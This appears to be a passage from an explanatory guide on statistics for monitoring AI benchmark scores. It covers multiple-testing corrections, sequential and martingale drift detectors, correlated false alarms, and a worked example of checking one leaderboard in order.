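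The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 25 tests below 5%, each test must use a threshold of 0.2%. This stricter threshold lowers power, as the table shows for a real fall of three standard errors.

| Tests on the board | Threshold for each test | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|
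| 1 | 5% | 85% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 75 | 0.067% | 34% |

A tester with 75 detectors would need about 2.2 times as many runs of each to get back to 85%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure loses less power because it controls the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. The tester ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed.) With 25 tests and a permitted share of 5%, the limit is 0.2% for the smallest, 0.4% for the second smallest, 0.6% for the third and so on. The tester finds the largest *p*-value within its limit and flags it along with all the smaller ones.

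Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.04%, 0.15%, 0.45%, 0.7% and 3%, and the other 20 are above 5%. Uncorrected tests would flag five models and Bonferroni only the first two. Benjamini–Hochberg would flag four, because 0.7% is below the fourth limit of 0.8% and 3% is above the fifth limit of 1%. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that can investigate several alarms and accept an occasional false one. Bonferroni is better if a single false alarm would be harmful, for example because the site publishes it as an accusation.

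### Looking again every day

Both corrections cover a fixed batch of tests, but a monitor keeps testing. A team that applied Benjamini–Hochberg every day at the 5% level would still get a false alarm about every 20 days if nothing changed. Repetition also raises the risk when there is only one test. If a tester adds new runs each day and tests the growing total at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm reaches about 19% by the tenth test and 25% by the twentieth, and it keeps rising towards 100%.

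Sequential methods set their thresholds to account for repeated testing. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) replaced their earlier method, which repeated an ordinary test on a sliding window, with one whose threshold rises as data accumulate. This keeps the chance of a first false alarm at each test at a chosen value. The user sets that value through the average run length, the average number of observations between false alarms. They warn that a false alarm every 100 observations may be far too many if each one leads to costly work, and that one every 5,000 may be necessary. For a detector that receives one score a day, these intervals are about three months and almost 14 years.

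Sliding windows also often produce several false alarms in a row, because consecutive windows share most of their data. The commercial monitor agentstatus.dev, which compares AI agents with their own seven-day averages, recorded 1,540,508 "drift events" in 30 days. According to the site, one prolonged fall can generate hundreds of these events, so they are not separate incidents.

Some monitors set a very high threshold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months, or over half a million checks in total. Each check used the probabilities that a model assigned to single tokens. If the measurements were normally distributed, a threshold of three standard deviations above the average would have produced roughly 700 false alarms. The researchers instead required 12 standard deviations and a minimum size of change. They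 had no record of the true changes, so they could not measure how many smaller changes this threshold missed.

The delay can be long even with a careful sequential method. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a test in which questions for a deployed model became gradually harder until its error rate passed a set limit. The monitor kept false alarms below the target of 15%, but it didn't raise the alarm until about step 500, although the error rate had passed the limit at step 280.

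### When the guarantee fails

Another family of monitors limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. *WATCH* (2025) describes them in terms of betting. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the next score will look unusual compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the money should not grow. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the monitor can use 20 units as its alarm threshold.

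The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used such a monitor to decide when to adjust a program that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With exchangeable artificial scores, the monitor fired in at most 1 of 60 runs. With real data and no added faults, it fired in all 135 runs, when the guarantee would have allowed about seven.

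The theorem was not at fault. The real data may have contained real changes, and the monitor in this experiment differed slightly from the textbook version. But *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the textbook version also fired on the real data, and identified overlapping data as one cause. Each score compared a forecast of 96 future values with what happened, and consecutive forecasts shared 95 of those values. In a simulation with no changes, the monitor fired in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each score used fresh data and in 58 or 59 when the data overlapped. Spacing the forecasts 96 steps apart removed the excess alarms.

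The same mistake is easy to make when monitoring benchmarks. A 28-day average checked daily shares 27 of its 28 days with the previous day's average, and the canary's 24-hour window shares 23 of its 24 hours with the previous window. The Page–Hinkley detectors avoid this by using each day's result only once, though low scores may still come in clusters.

A false alarm can also do harm through the response it triggers. In Han and Qu's experiment, alarms triggered adjustments that raised one weather forecast's average squared error from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. AI Stupid Level sells a service that chooses a model for each request and ranks any model with an open alarm behind those without one. This response is milder because the flagged model remains available, but a false alarm still sends customers to a model that may suit them less well.

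A detector that never fires raises no false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that a detector works. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which every day's data came from the same set of census records, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, widely used in credit scoring, fired on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records and on fewer than two with 200. MMD, another detector, almost never fired, but it also missed every change that Singh later introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a better balance, raising less than one false alarm in 30 days and detecting changes 30% to 90% of the time, depending on their size.

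Singh's detailed results list identical false-alarm counts with and without Bonferroni correction, although he also concludes that the correction greatly reduces false alarms and reduces detection somewhat, as theory predicts. For 14 variables he gives a corrected threshold of 0.007, but 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036. Fourteen independent tests at the uncorrected 0.05 threshold would raise an alarm on about half of all days, far more often than he found, so his supposedly uncorrected runs may also have been corrected.

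### Alarms that share a cause

The calculations for 20 and 25 detectors assumed that the detectors were independent, but detectors on one board share servers, tasks and scoring software. Suppose a fault in the testing platform moves every model's score up and down together with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each model's score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Any two models' scores then have a correlation of 9 / (9 + 2.25) = 0.8.

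If two detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and are independent, both fire by chance 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed noise, they fire together about 2.4% of the time, nearly ten times as often. When one fires falsely, the other has almost a 50% chance of doing the same, so a second alarm adds little evidence of a real change.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it bunches them together. With 25 independent detectors that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of ten or more false alarms at once is less than one in a million. If that many detectors do fire together, the alarms almost certainly have a common cause, and AI Stupid Level treats simultaneous movement across providers as a reason to check its own platform. An analyst can also subtract the board's median change from each model's change to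 remove the shared part. This would hide a real decline that affected most of the models, although such a decline seems unlikely across six competing developers.

The Bonferroni correction still works when tests are correlated, provided each test is valid by itself, but it becomes stricter than necessary. The usual guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some forms of positive correlation. Neither correction helps if the shared cause is a change in the benchmark, because the scores really did fall and the mistake is in the explanation.

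Plateau, saturation and regression alarms on the same series are also dependent because one cause can set off several of them. A ceiling sets off the plateau alarm and bunches the top scores together, which raises a measure such as the saturation index. A changed harness can set off all three alarms. If a shorter time limit makes every model fail the longest tasks, scores fall, no model sets a new record, and the best models may bunch together just below the new, lower maximum score.

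### Checking one board in order

Suppose a board tests six models on the same 500 items every month. This month it raises eight alarms: a regression for each of the six models, a plateau because the best score has not risen for half a year, and saturation because the top three are within about a point of each other.

| Model | Last month | This month | This month, old harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.2% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
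| B | 92.8% | 86.6% | 92.6% |
| C | 92.4% | 86.0% | 92.6% |
| D | 88.0% | 78.2% | 84.0% |
| E | 78.0% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| F | 70.0% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

The analyst should first check the test version and the harness, because five of the six models fell by 5.6 to 6.4 points, which suggests a common cause. The items are the same, but the log shows that an update shortened the time limit. When the analyst reruns all six models with the old limit, four return to within 0.2 points of last month's scores. Starting with a significance test would have been a mistake. Falls of about 6 points on 500 shared items are far too large for chance, so the test would have confirmed six regressions that were mostly due to the time limit.

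The next check is whether noise could explain the falls in the two models that still score lower. Model E lost 30 items that it had solved last month and gained 25, so its 1-point fall is only about 0.7 standard errors. Model D lost 38 and gained 18, so its 4-point fall is 2.7 standard errors, with a *p*-value of 0.7%. This is just below the Bonferroni limit of 0.83% for six tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

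To interpret the plateau and saturation alarms, the analyst looks for the benchmark's ceiling by checking the items that none of the top three models solved, and finds that 30 of the benchmark's 500 items are faulty. If no model can pass a faulty item, the ceiling is 94%. Model A solves 465 of the 470 sound items. The ceiling therefore explains both alarms, and neither is evidence that progress has stopped. Looking for the ceiling before checking the harness would have misled the analyst, because the top three models' scores were then bunched at about 87%.

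Only model D's fall may still reflect a loss of capability. The analyst first reads the 38 lost items to see whether the answers are wrong or just formatted differently, and finds that nearly all are wrong. A second run on another day gives 84.2%, so the fall is not limited to one day. Model D, as its provider serves it, has become worse at these tasks, but the analyst can't tell from the scores whether the provider changed the model or how it runs.
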